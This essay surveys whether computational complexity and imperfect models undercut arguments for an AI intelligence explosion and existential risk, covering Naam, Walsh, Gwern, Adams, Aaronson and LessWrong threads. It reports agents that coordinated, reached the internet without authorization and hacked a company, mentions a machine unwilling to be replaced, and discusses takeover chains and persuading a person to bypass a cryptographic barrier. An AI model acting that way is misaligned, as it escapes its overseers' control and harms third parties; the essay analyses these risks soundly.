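# Computational complexity and imperfect models as objections to AI existential risk

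## The intelligence-explosion argument and the ideas needed to test it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability that occurs when AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The possibility of one is a common reason for thinking that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Proponents hold that this risk is serious. Some critics argue that computational complexity, or the fact that everyone's models of the world are imperfect, undermines that claim.

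The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage a further 19%, and intelligence would level off at about double that of the first AI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replied that we can infer very little about what an AI can do from this kind of hardness, because an AI can accept approximate answers and use more hardware, and a small advantage over people may have very large consequences.

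### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

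In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Later retellings usually omit this detail.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) restates the argument as a sequence in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term whether the gains explode or fizzle out, which is helpful because the loop could exist without accelerating. AI already contributes to AI research, but AI researchers remain divided on whether that leads to an explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

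David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the assumption that turns the loop into an explosion and called it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without it, intelligence can keep increasing forever and never rise much above its starting level. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in one generation yields a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, and all the gains compound to a total of only about 21%. Chalmers thought the thesis was the most promising part of the argument to challenge. But the thesis only has to hold for some class of systems, over a range that extends far beyond human ability.

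Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or compute bounds on it, so forecasts built on it rest on intuition. This is a fair criticism of a lot of loose talk, but Good's argument can be made without the word. Chalmers gave a version that needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and other capacities that rise with it. An AI that is better at programming can write a successor that is better still, and if scientific or strategic ability rises with programming ability, the successor will be better at those too. The argument then depends heavily on these abilities rising together, and nothing guarantees that the correlations found in people also hold in machines.

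### From an explosion to existential risk

Good's argument stops at machines much more capable than people. To reach existential risk from there, a proponent needs a longer chain:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. The loop speeds up as the systems improve.
3. The process ends far above human ability.
4. Systems that capable could defeat human attempts to control them.
5. Some of them would.

The evidence on AI's ability to do AI research has changed quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

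The argument that the loop speeds up starts from how many automated researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That implies an automated workforce of about 20 million, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, assuming expert-level systems cost no more to run than present ones. Leading companies, by comparison, employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues also identify four sources of friction: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. The dispute over how quickly research gets harder is about whether these frictions are enough to stop the loop from speeding up.

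Chalmers supported the claim that the process ends far above human ability with the modest premise that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of information processing. Those limits rule out infinite growth, but they may still be very far above us.

The last two steps concern conflict. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If two agents in a shared environment have conflicting goals and very different levels of intelligence, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. That follows almost directly from the definition, so the empirical question is how much of this ability a real AI would have. The paper also reviews two ideas, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, that bear on whether some AIs would use this ability against people. The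 first is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The second is that means such as self-preservation and acquiring resources are useful for very different goals.

There is now some direct evidence of unwanted behaviour, though in far less capable systems than those the argument concerns. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI assigned about 1,200 of its agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that AI systems can cooperate to act outside their intended scope, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a future system would seek lasting control.

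The loop's speed also affects these last steps. Ord points out that a fast loop would probably accelerate AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. A fast loop would also allow a single misaligned system to corrupt every system built after it.

### What "hard" means in complexity theory

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. A "problem" is a family of questions, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and each particular list is an instance. The size of an instance is written n, which here is the number of cities. Theorists count the steps a method takes as a function of n. They mostly leave out how long each step takes, since that depends on the machine.

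Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (up to a constant multiple). It is exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, a task that needs n² steps takes ten microseconds at n = 100. A task that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about a second at n = 30, thirteen days at n = 50, 36 years at n = 60 and 40 trillion years at n = 100. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if it can be solved in principle, but only with resources that grow too fast with its size.

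On the 2ⁿ task, making the machine a thousand times faster adds only about ten to the n it can handle in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The old machine could handle n = 30 in a second, and the new one can handle about n = 40. A millionfold speedup would add only about 20. On the n² task, the thousandfold speedup lets the machine handle instances about 32 times larger. If improving an AI were like the 2ⁿ task, each large gain in thinking power would produce only a small, fixed improvement.

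This calculation assumes a fixed method, however. A better method that took 2^(n/2) steps would double the size of the largest instance that could be solved, and it would still be exponential. The calculation also doesn't show how useful ten more units of n would be, which depends on the task.

Most of the discussion uses two classes of problem, P and NP. P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find one quickly. Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a round trip through a given set of cities that is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. You can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but finding a short enough one by brute force could mean trying about 60 million billion routes for just 20 cities.

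A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for all of them. No such method exists unless P = NP, which almost all specialists reject but nobody has disproved. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard, and so are Adams's two other examples, deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula and choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. These results appeal to critics because they apply to every possible algorithm, including those no human would ever think of, so even a very clever system could not avoid them.

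Much of the later argument depends on the difference between worst-case and average-case hardness. NP-hardness is worst-case hardness. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some instances, but those instances may be rare or contrived. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, which means hardness on instances typical of a stated distribution, and it needs its own proof or evidence. Cryptographers need average-case hardness because a cipher that protects only a few unusual keys is useless. Logistics companies, by contrast, have to solve only the routing problems they actually meet, and Gwern notes that people have found exact solutions for instances with as many as 85,900 cities.

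The other qualification is that the theorem about shortest routes concerns exact answers, and in practice a nearly shortest route is usually good enough. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was, by 2007, within 0.0474% of the best possible length. For some problems, though, even getting close to the best answer is provably NP-hard, which theorists call hardness of approximation. One example is satisfying as many conditions as possible in a logical formula where each condition involves three variables. Setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas where it is possible to satisfy every condition.

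To apply complexity theory to the design of minds, a critic has to specify what n is, which instances an AI would face and how good a solution has to be. In Naam's calculation, n is intelligence itself, and the square comes from an analogy with simulating molecules. The calculation uses the terms of complexity theory, but it is a hypothesis about how research gets harder rather than an application of a theorem.

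### Two kinds of imperfect model

"The models are imperfect" can mean two different things. One is that the AI's own models, its predictions about the world and itself, are imperfect. An AI trying to take control would have to anticipate people, institutions and the results of its own actions, and its errors might accumulate until the plan failed. An AI redesigning itself would also have to predict which changes were improvements. Naam briefly notes that fast approximate methods can give wrong answers, which matters a lot if an AI relies on those answers to redesign itself.

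The phrase can also refer to analysts' models, meaning the arguments, equations and simulations that people use to forecast self-improving AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad objects to such models, arguing that the case for an explosion depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

These objections succeed or fail for different reasons. If an AI's own models have errors that no amount of ability can remove, the AI is less dangerous. To establish this, a critic must show that the errors persist as systems improve and that they matter in a contest with people, whose models have errors too. Errors in analysts' models leave the danger unchanged but make it harder to estimate. This second claim is much easier to support, since a critic need only show that the evidence about AI risk is thin. But it proves less, because an unreliable forecast of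 catastrophe can be wrong in either direction, and a confident forecast of safety would also need a good model.

The objections therefore bear on different parts of the chain:

| Step | Hardness of problems | Errors in the AI's own models | Errors in analysts' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | Little force, since AI already does much of it | Some force: research requires judging which ideas will work | Little force, since direct measurements exist |
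| The loop speeds up | Main target: each gain may cost more than the last | Some force: an AI may mistake a harmful change for an improvement | Main target: growth equations may not extrapolate |
| It ends far above human ability | Strong, if hardness sets in early | Some force: errors may limit useful ability | Strong: nobody has observed this range |
| Such systems could defeat human control | Some force: planning can itself be intractable | Main target: plans may fail in an unpredictable world | Some force: the scenarios are hard to test |
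| Some would | None directly; this depends on their goals | None directly | Some force: present behaviour may not predict future behaviour |

Some routes to catastrophe skip the middle of this chain. Everitt and colleagues note that AI at or above human level could cause serious harm without an explosion, through social manipulation, new kinds of warfare or shifts in power. People might use AI to make a pathogen. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes "accumulative" risks, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually reduces a society's resilience until the society collapses. Even without acceleration, steady progress could take AI past human ability in the areas that matter for control, though later and with more warning. A proof that the loop cannot speed up would therefore rule out only the fastest of these dangers.

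## The case that hard problems block runaway self-improvement

Critics who appeal to complexity theory usually accept that machines could become more capable than people. But they doubt that progress would speed up as AI improves AI, because each gain in ability may be much harder to achieve than the last.

### Naam's calculation

Ramez Naam made his argument in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, around February 2014. He started with computational chemistry, a field that dates from the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did then, but chemists still can't simulate most molecules exactly. They would have to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and Naam says this takes so much computing beyond a few electrons that nobody bothers. If each added electron doubled the computing needed, for instance, a trillionfold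 increase in computing would let chemists add only 40 electrons. Approximate methods are faster, but the fastest are also the least accurate, and their computing time still grows with the square of the size of the system.

Naam then supposed that designing an intelligence is an N² problem too. In the original post, which Gwern quotes, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. On an N² problem, a designer with twice the ability can handle a problem √2 (about 1.41) times as large. So if the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, the successor's is 1.41, about 70% of 2.

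This calculation is mistaken because the team, with an intelligence of 1, had already built an AI with an intelligence of 2, so an AI with twice the team's ability should reach √2 times 2, or about 2.83. Naam later corrected the post to make the successor 40% more intelligent than its designer instead of 30% less. The original conclusion was odd in any case because, as Gwern notes, an AI can always produce a successor as good as itself by copying itself.

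The corrected version still levels off at twice the intelligence of the first AI, because each AI exceeds its designer by only the square root of the previous factor. If difficulty grows with intelligence raised to some other power k, the same reasoning puts the ceiling at 2^(1/(k−1)) times the first AI:

| Power k | Ceiling, as a multiple of the first AI's intelligence |
|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | None |
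| 1.1 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.41 |

Naam's second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, included growth curves that a reader, Paul Baumbart, calculated from a model of this kind, in which intelligence means the ability to do AI research and development. The curves converged for almost any difficulty steeper than linear, and exponential difficulty gave the lowest curve. Naam thought exponential difficulty was a realistic possibility because finding an exact shortest route and simulating quantum systems both have it. The curves leave out general progress in hardware, but he said they include any better hardware the AI designs for itself.

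The conclusion is very sensitive to k, and Naam chose k by analogy. At k = 1.1 the process converges, but only after a thousandfold gain, which would be more than enough for the proponents' argument. The novelist William Hertling made a related point in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014). He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

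Naam also made an argument that doesn't depend on an assumed exponent. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next generation. This is already a loop of improvement, run by an organization with far more brainpower than any individual. The loop helped to drive decades of progress, but the time chips took to double in performance stayed roughly constant. Computer chess looks similar. Exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in playing strength, according to a blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre.

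Intel's history is good evidence that a loop of this kind need not take off in days, but it fits the N² model less well. Under that model, the gains should have shrunk with every generation. Instead, chips kept improving by about the same factor, presumably because the industry kept adding people and money, which an AI company could also do.

Naam also pointed out that the first AI smarter than any one person would still be much less capable than the tens or hundreds of thousands of people who built its hardware and software. That was a reasonable point about a single machine, but it is weaker if a company can run about 20 million automated researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate.

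### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, put a complexity argument alongside five others. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only the runaway growth. His other five arguments were:

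- **Fast thinking dog:** Speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess.
- **Anthropocentric:** There is no reason to think that human intelligence is the special level at which rapid gains begin.
- **Meta-intelligence:** Being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it.
- **Diminishing returns:** AI research tends to make its easy gains first, so a machine might improve itself forever without ever doubling its intelligence.
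- **Limits of intelligence:** Physical laws, or limits that emerge in complex systems, may cap intelligence at a level not far above ours.

Walsh considered the meta-intelligence argument one of the strongest, and supported it by observing that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves. This evidence is out of date now that AI writes most of the approved code at a leading AI company. But the argument's distinction between doing a task and improving one's ability to do it is still real, because an AI that can write code for experiments won't necessarily find a better learning algorithm.

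His complexity argument is that even exponential improvement makes little progress on some problems. If computing power doubles every year, then on a task that takes 2ⁿ steps, the largest manageable n rises by only one each year. On a task that takes 2^(n²) steps, getting from n = 10 to n = 20 would take 300 years. No amount of computing power helps with undecidable problems, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, because no method solves them in every case.

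Walsh acknowledged that a lot of complexity theory is about worst cases, and that AI mostly relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he added that heuristics have fundamental limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence couldn't solve some classes of problem even approximately. He didn't say which classes these are, or whether an AI would have to solve them to improve itself.

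### Hard problems in the design of computers

Participants on LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk since the late 2000s, tried to fill that gap. One early attempt was a comment on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post online by November 2011. The post argued informally that more intelligence might not bring the next discovery any closer. The commenter argued more precisely that designing circuits and managing memory both involve NP-hard problems, so an AI that tried to improve its own hardware and software could quickly run into diminishing returns.

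Memory management shows how such problems arise. A processor has a few very fast storage slots, and a program has many variables that could use them. Two variables can share a slot only if the program never needs both at once. This can be represented as a network in which each variable is a point, a line connects any two variables that the program needs at the same time, and each slot is a colour. The task is to colour the points so that no two connected points match. Deciding whether a given number of colours is enough is NP-hard for three colours or more.

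The most developed version of the argument is in a later thread, *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, which the user 27chaos started no later than February 2015. A commenter, apparently JoshuaZ, made the argument and gave further examples. One variant of the shortest-route problem comes up in circuit board design. Another NP-hard problem, which comes up in chip design, is to arrange the points of a network in a line so that connected points are never far apart. The commenter said that difficult instances of these problems do occur in practice.

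The list also included protein folding, which would matter to an AI that wanted to build machinery out of molecules. A common objection is that folding can't be very hard because nature does it all the time. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, which responds to the AI-risk proponent Eliezer Yudkowsky, answers that living things use only the sequences that evolution kept over billions of years. Their folding doesn't show that the general problem is easy, and in standard models it is NP-hard. The reply is correct, but a designer who can choose which proteins to use could also stick to the ones that fold easily.

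The commenter on the Unique Games thread saw two weaknesses in the simple argument that NP-hardness blocks self-improvement. First, an exponential-time algorithm might still be fast enough at the problem sizes that matter. Second, most of the relevant problems are optimization problems, where a nearly optimal answer is usually fine, such as a chip design whose wires are 1% longer than necessary.

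### Why approximation may not be a way out

Results on hardness of approximation show that many NP-hard problems remain hard even when a close approximation would do. These results build on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of the early 1990s. The theorem gives a way to rewrite any proof that a computer can check quickly, so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen bits has a good chance of catching an error. Each spot check is a condition on those few bits. If the statement is true, some proof meets all of the conditions, but if it is false, every attempted proof breaks at least a fixed fraction of them. A fast method that could estimate closely enough how many conditions can be met at once would therefore solve every problem in NP.

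The commenter illustrated what this means with a problem called minimum vertex cover. Imagine a building whose corridors meet at junctions, where a camera at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. The problem is to watch all the corridors with as few cameras as possible. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but a simple method never uses more than twice the minimum:

1. Pick any corridor that no camera watches yet.
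2. Put a camera at each end of it.
3. Repeat until the cameras watch every corridor.

No two corridors picked in step 1 share a junction, because a camera at that junction would already have been watching the second corridor. Even the best solution therefore needs at least one separate camera for each. The method uses two for each, so it uses at most twice as many cameras as the best solution.

By the time of the thread, theorists building on the PCP theorem had shown that guaranteeing anything below about 1.36 times the minimum is NP-hard. That left open whether a fast method could guarantee a factor between 1.36 and 2, such as 1.5 or 1.9. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard, so no fast method can guarantee even 1.999 unless P = NP.

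The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns networks in which every point is given one of a fixed number of colours, and each connection has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one point, following the rules from point to point, and trying another starting colour if this leads to a contradiction. This method stops working when even a few rules have to be broken, because following one of those rules can spread wrong colours through the rest of the network. As stated in the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* (2011), the conjecture is that, for some number of colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some colouring satisfies at least 99% of the rules from networks in which no colouring satisfies more than 1%.

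The commenter leaned weakly towards thinking the conjecture was false. Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reported that theorists had got about halfway to a proof.

The conjecture also implies that, for a wide range of problems, no fast method can guarantee better results than a standard technique called semidefinite programming. This technique replaces each yes-or-no choice with an arrow that can point in any direction, solves the resulting smoother problem, and then rounds each arrow back to a yes or a no. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. A random division puts half of the connections between the groups on average. In the mid-1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson used semidefinite programming to guarantee at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the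 conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more.

If the conjecture is true, this result strongly supports the critics. On problems like these, people would already have found the best guarantee that any fast method can offer (unless P = NP), so a more intelligent designer could not find a better one. Quantum computers probably wouldn't change this. Most theorists doubt that they can solve NP-hard problems quickly, and if they can't, the same barriers to approximation apply to them. The commenter still worried about possible exceptions, and said it would be a really bad idea to give a new AI access to a quantum computer.

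### From hard problems to a slow loop

The commenter concluded that if the conjecture is true, we should doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen in general. This doesn't follow from the conjecture alone, because a guarantee has to cover every possible instance, while an AI designing a chip only needs a good layout for that chip. It can use a method that does badly on networks that engineers would never design. One participant objected that problems in the physical world have a lot of exploitable structure, since things mostly interact with their neighbours.

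The commenter answered that for most natural NP-hard problems, average instances look about as hard as the worst ones. If true, this would fill the gap, but the commenter described the evidence as mainly empirical and said that even stating the claim precisely was an open problem. The 2011 comment had allowed for the opposite possibility, that average instances are easy and that those that arise in practice are regular enough to solve efficiently.

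There is a theoretical reason to expect many hard instances, but it gives the critics little support. If the number of hard instances grew only polynomially with instance size, a program could store all their answers in a table of manageable length and look them up, which theorists strongly believe to be impossible for NP-hard problems. But the number of possible instances grows exponentially, so the hard ones can outnumber any polynomial and still be a vanishingly small share of the total.

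Another participant in *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI* extended the argument beyond self-improvement. If many important problems have no practical solution, even a superintelligent AI may not gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The participant gave the example of economics, where many problems remain unsolved despite much effort. This version could matter more for existential risk, because it would apply even to an AI that had become very capable without runaway self-improvement.

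Hardness could also make the risk worse if it obstructed the design of safe AI more than the design of capable AI. 27chaos had started the thread with the worry that satisfying human values, which are numerous and sometimes contradictory, resembles satisfying as many colouring rules as possible. "FAI" in the title stands for "friendly AI", an AI that reliably serves those values, and 27chaos feared that building one might be intractable. One reply was that we would have to be unusually unlucky for an AI to be able to manipulate people efficiently while people could not specify constraints they would be happy with. That seems plausible, but nobody in the thread gave a formal argument for either side.

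*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong post from early 2015, applied complexity theory to the design of minds. It treats design as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence. The number of possible programs doubles with each added bit of length, and the post conjectures that the difficulty of the search also grows exponentially with length. Evolution produced human intelligence, but the post attributes this to luck. In a large enough universe, evolution would succeed somewhere, and intelligent observers would exist only where it did.

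The post concluded that people would have to reverse-engineer the brain to create superhuman AI, and that even then they could improve only its easier parts. Developers have since trained neural networks on large amounts of data, without reverse-engineering the brain, and the resulting general-purpose systems do a lot of AI research. However hard it is to find the best possible design, people have found very useful ones. A commenter had anticipated this, objecting that complexity theory describes how computational requirements grow and is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to reach any fixed level of intelligence.

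### Hardness as a barrier to any mind

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, made the most general version of the argument in April 2026. He contrasts intelligence, which has no technical definition, with hardness, which has a precise one. Hardness results cover every possible method and hold for any machine that works on the same principles as the computers we know how to build. Adams therefore thinks that the intractability results "don't care how smart" an AI is. By contrast, he calls an estimate of the probability of doom "a type error, not a number".

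Adams argues that hard problems turn up often in ordinary settings, so they would limit an AI in much the same way that they limit us. He therefore rejects the assumption that an AI much smarter than humans would have godlike computational powers. He says people usually grant this assumption and then argue about whether the AI could affect the physical world, for example by deceiving people or seizing a power grid.

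Adams also suggests that people who want obstacles around AI should base them on hard problems, as cryptographers do when they design systems so that reading a message without the key requires solving one. He doesn't give a design. One possibility would be laboratory equipment that accepts only commands with a valid digital signature, which an AI could not forge without solving a hard problem.

A barrier like this would need average-case hardness, as ciphers do, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have it. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attacks have failed, but OpenAI and Anthropic have recently reported new cryptographic weaknesses. The barrier would also limit only what an AI could compute, so an AI that persuaded an authorized person to sign a command wouldn't have to forge the signature.

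Adams admits that he has no exact way to translate cryptography into AI safety. He is more confident that proponents should produce a formal theory at least as stringent as complexity theory before governments nationalize the AI industry or ban whole branches of computing research. The claim that hard problems will confine an AI also doesn't meet that standard yet, because nobody has proved that building a more capable AI requires solving hard instances of any of these problems.

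## The reply that hardness does not limit what matters

Getting from "this problem is NP-hard" to "AI will make little difference" takes several steps, and critics usually leave most of them out. Gwern filled them in so that he could test each one. Slightly condensed, his reconstruction is:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Nobody can solve such a task unless it is small.
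3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

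Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he thinks each of the first five is questionable or false. Refuting any one of them would make the argument unsound, though its conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

### Ways round worst-case hardness

Gwern's examples of tasks that are hard in theory include planning routes, proving theorems, playing Go and training neural networks. Training is a good test case because today's AI depends on it. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of just three artificial neurons can classify a given set of examples without error. Yet companies routinely train networks with billions of adjustable weights. The theorem covers every possible set of examples, however contrived, and requires perfect classification, while developers only need a network that does well on the data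 they have. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) draws the more modest lesson that the existence of good weights is no general reason to expect a training method to find them in a reasonable time.

The simplest way round a worst-case result is to rely on typical instances. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take about n² steps to sort a list of n items if they are in an unlucky order. Merge sort never needs more than about n log n, but programmers often choose Quicksort because it is usually faster. Much harder problems can also take less time than their worst case suggests. Gwern cites a program from 2012 that turns planning problems into logical formulas and then looks for values that satisfy them. It solved one formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, without undoing a single choice.

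An agent can also exploit special structure in a problem. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs provably needs at least about n log n comparisons in the worst case. But to sort a million whole-number exam marks between 0 and 100, you can keep 101 counters, add one to the matching counter for each mark, and then read off the totals in order. This takes about a million steps, and the bound doesn't apply because the method never compares two marks.

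Sometimes it is easier to change a problem than to solve it. Warehouse robots may be worse than people at finding their way around, so companies put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robots don't have to be good at it.

Gwern also recommends randomness, which is a weaker response to hardness. A randomized method may give a wrong answer, but you can run it again. If each run misses an existing solution at most half the time, the chance that fifty runs all miss it is less than one in a quadrillion. However, Scott Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, describes a widely held conjecture that ordinary methods can solve in polynomial time any problem that randomized methods can. If that is right, randomness saves time on problems that were already tractable but doesn't make NP-hard problems tractable.

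Aaronson, a complexity theorist, is also wary of the claim that good enough solutions are almost always available in practice. Sometimes they are, but all of cryptography depends on cases where they aren't. He thinks our experience is biased because nobody attempts the searches that look hopeless. One of his examples is a search for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia, which would be a sensible project if P = NP and the method were fast in practice. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson adds that asking for the best possible solution often leads straight to the hard instances. An AI searching for the best possible design for its successor might therefore run into hard instances that it might avoid by looking only for a design better than its own.

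*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on LessWrong, goes further than Gwern and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human ability. That goes too far, because Aaronson reports a strong correlation between what is solvable in polynomial time and what is solvable in practice. Most of the problems in P that people care about take linear, quadratic or cubic time, and most of those outside P take exponential time with every known method. So NP-hardness is evidence that a task will be difficult, though it doesn't prove that the instances an AI would meet are hard. The premise that most tasks are intractable looks false, but some useful tasks are quite plausibly intractable on ordinary instances.

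### How small advantages add up

Problems that really are hard for machines are hard for people too. Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that there are excellent reasons to think people can't solve NP-complete problems (the hardest problems in NP) in polynomial time. If we could, we should also be able to factor enormous numbers, and we can't. He later pointed out that P ≠ NP therefore wouldn't stop robots from taking over the world. They would only need to be smarter than us, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, and wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly.

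Gwern argues that two agents bound by the same theorems can still differ substantially in what they can solve, because complexity classes ignore constant factors such as hardware speed and the quality of the program. Careful programming and specialized chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude. He thinks an agent with these advantages might handle problems twice or ten times as large. That is realistic for a task that takes n² steps but not for one that takes 2ⁿ, where even a thousandfold speedup adds only about ten to n. For exact answers to problems of the second kind, the critics are right that the best agent will be only slightly ahead, unless it also has a better method.

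But being slightly ahead can be enough to win. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold once argued that some mathematical problems will always challenge computers, so people who work on them need never fear running out of work. He also mentioned chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes. Gwern points out that these games are hard in the same sense as those problems. No program plays either game perfectly, but programs win because people are even further from perfect play. According to 2021 research that Gwern cites, professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning with every move.

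He works through the effect with chess ratings. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at about 2882, and Komodo, probably the best chess program in 2016, had a rating of 3358. For a lead of 476 points, the formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Now suppose they play a five-game match, and treat every game as an independent win or loss with a 94% chance of a win. Komodo wins all five games with a probability of 73.4%, exactly four with 23.4% and exactly three with 3.0%. Altogether, it wins about 99.8% of matches, so Carlsen's chances fall from about one in 17 for a single game to one in 500 for the match.

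Allowing for draws makes the result more lopsided. An expected score of 94% could mean that Komodo wins 88% of games, draws 12% and never loses. It would then fail to win the match only if it drew all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

The example refutes the premise that small advantages must have small consequences, but it is less useful as a model of a conflict between AI and people. Chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI trying to take control would probably start with far fewer resources than its opponents. People would also have computers, as a participant in a Reddit discussion of Gwern's essay noted. Gwern replies in a footnote that by 2018 teams of people and programs no longer did better at these games than programs alone. That shows the people had stopped contributing, but in a real conflict people could still rely on a different AI, if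 they had one they trusted.

Gwern's second example is brains. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, but it isn't as good at catching mice as one might expect from that. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Each additional neuron probably brought a smaller gain than the one before, but the total was enough for people to take over the planet. This is only an analogy, since neuron counts are a crude measure of computing power, but it shows that steeply diminishing returns can still add up to very large consequences.

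The premise that many AIs would matter as little as one is the easiest to reject. Training a human Go champion takes at least 15 years, and most children who start never get close. DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero can run on a second computer as soon as someone copies it. No theorem about NP-hard problems limits copying, so even AI that was no better than people at any task could transform an economy if enough copies were running.

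### Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered all six of Walsh's arguments, even though he had published very similar ones himself in 2015. He had written then that, if P ≠ NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better solutions will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. In 2017 he gave complexity less weight. He argued that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but that a machine doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This answers the objection from undecidability well, but it doesn't address the possibility that designing a better AI is one of the very difficult problems.

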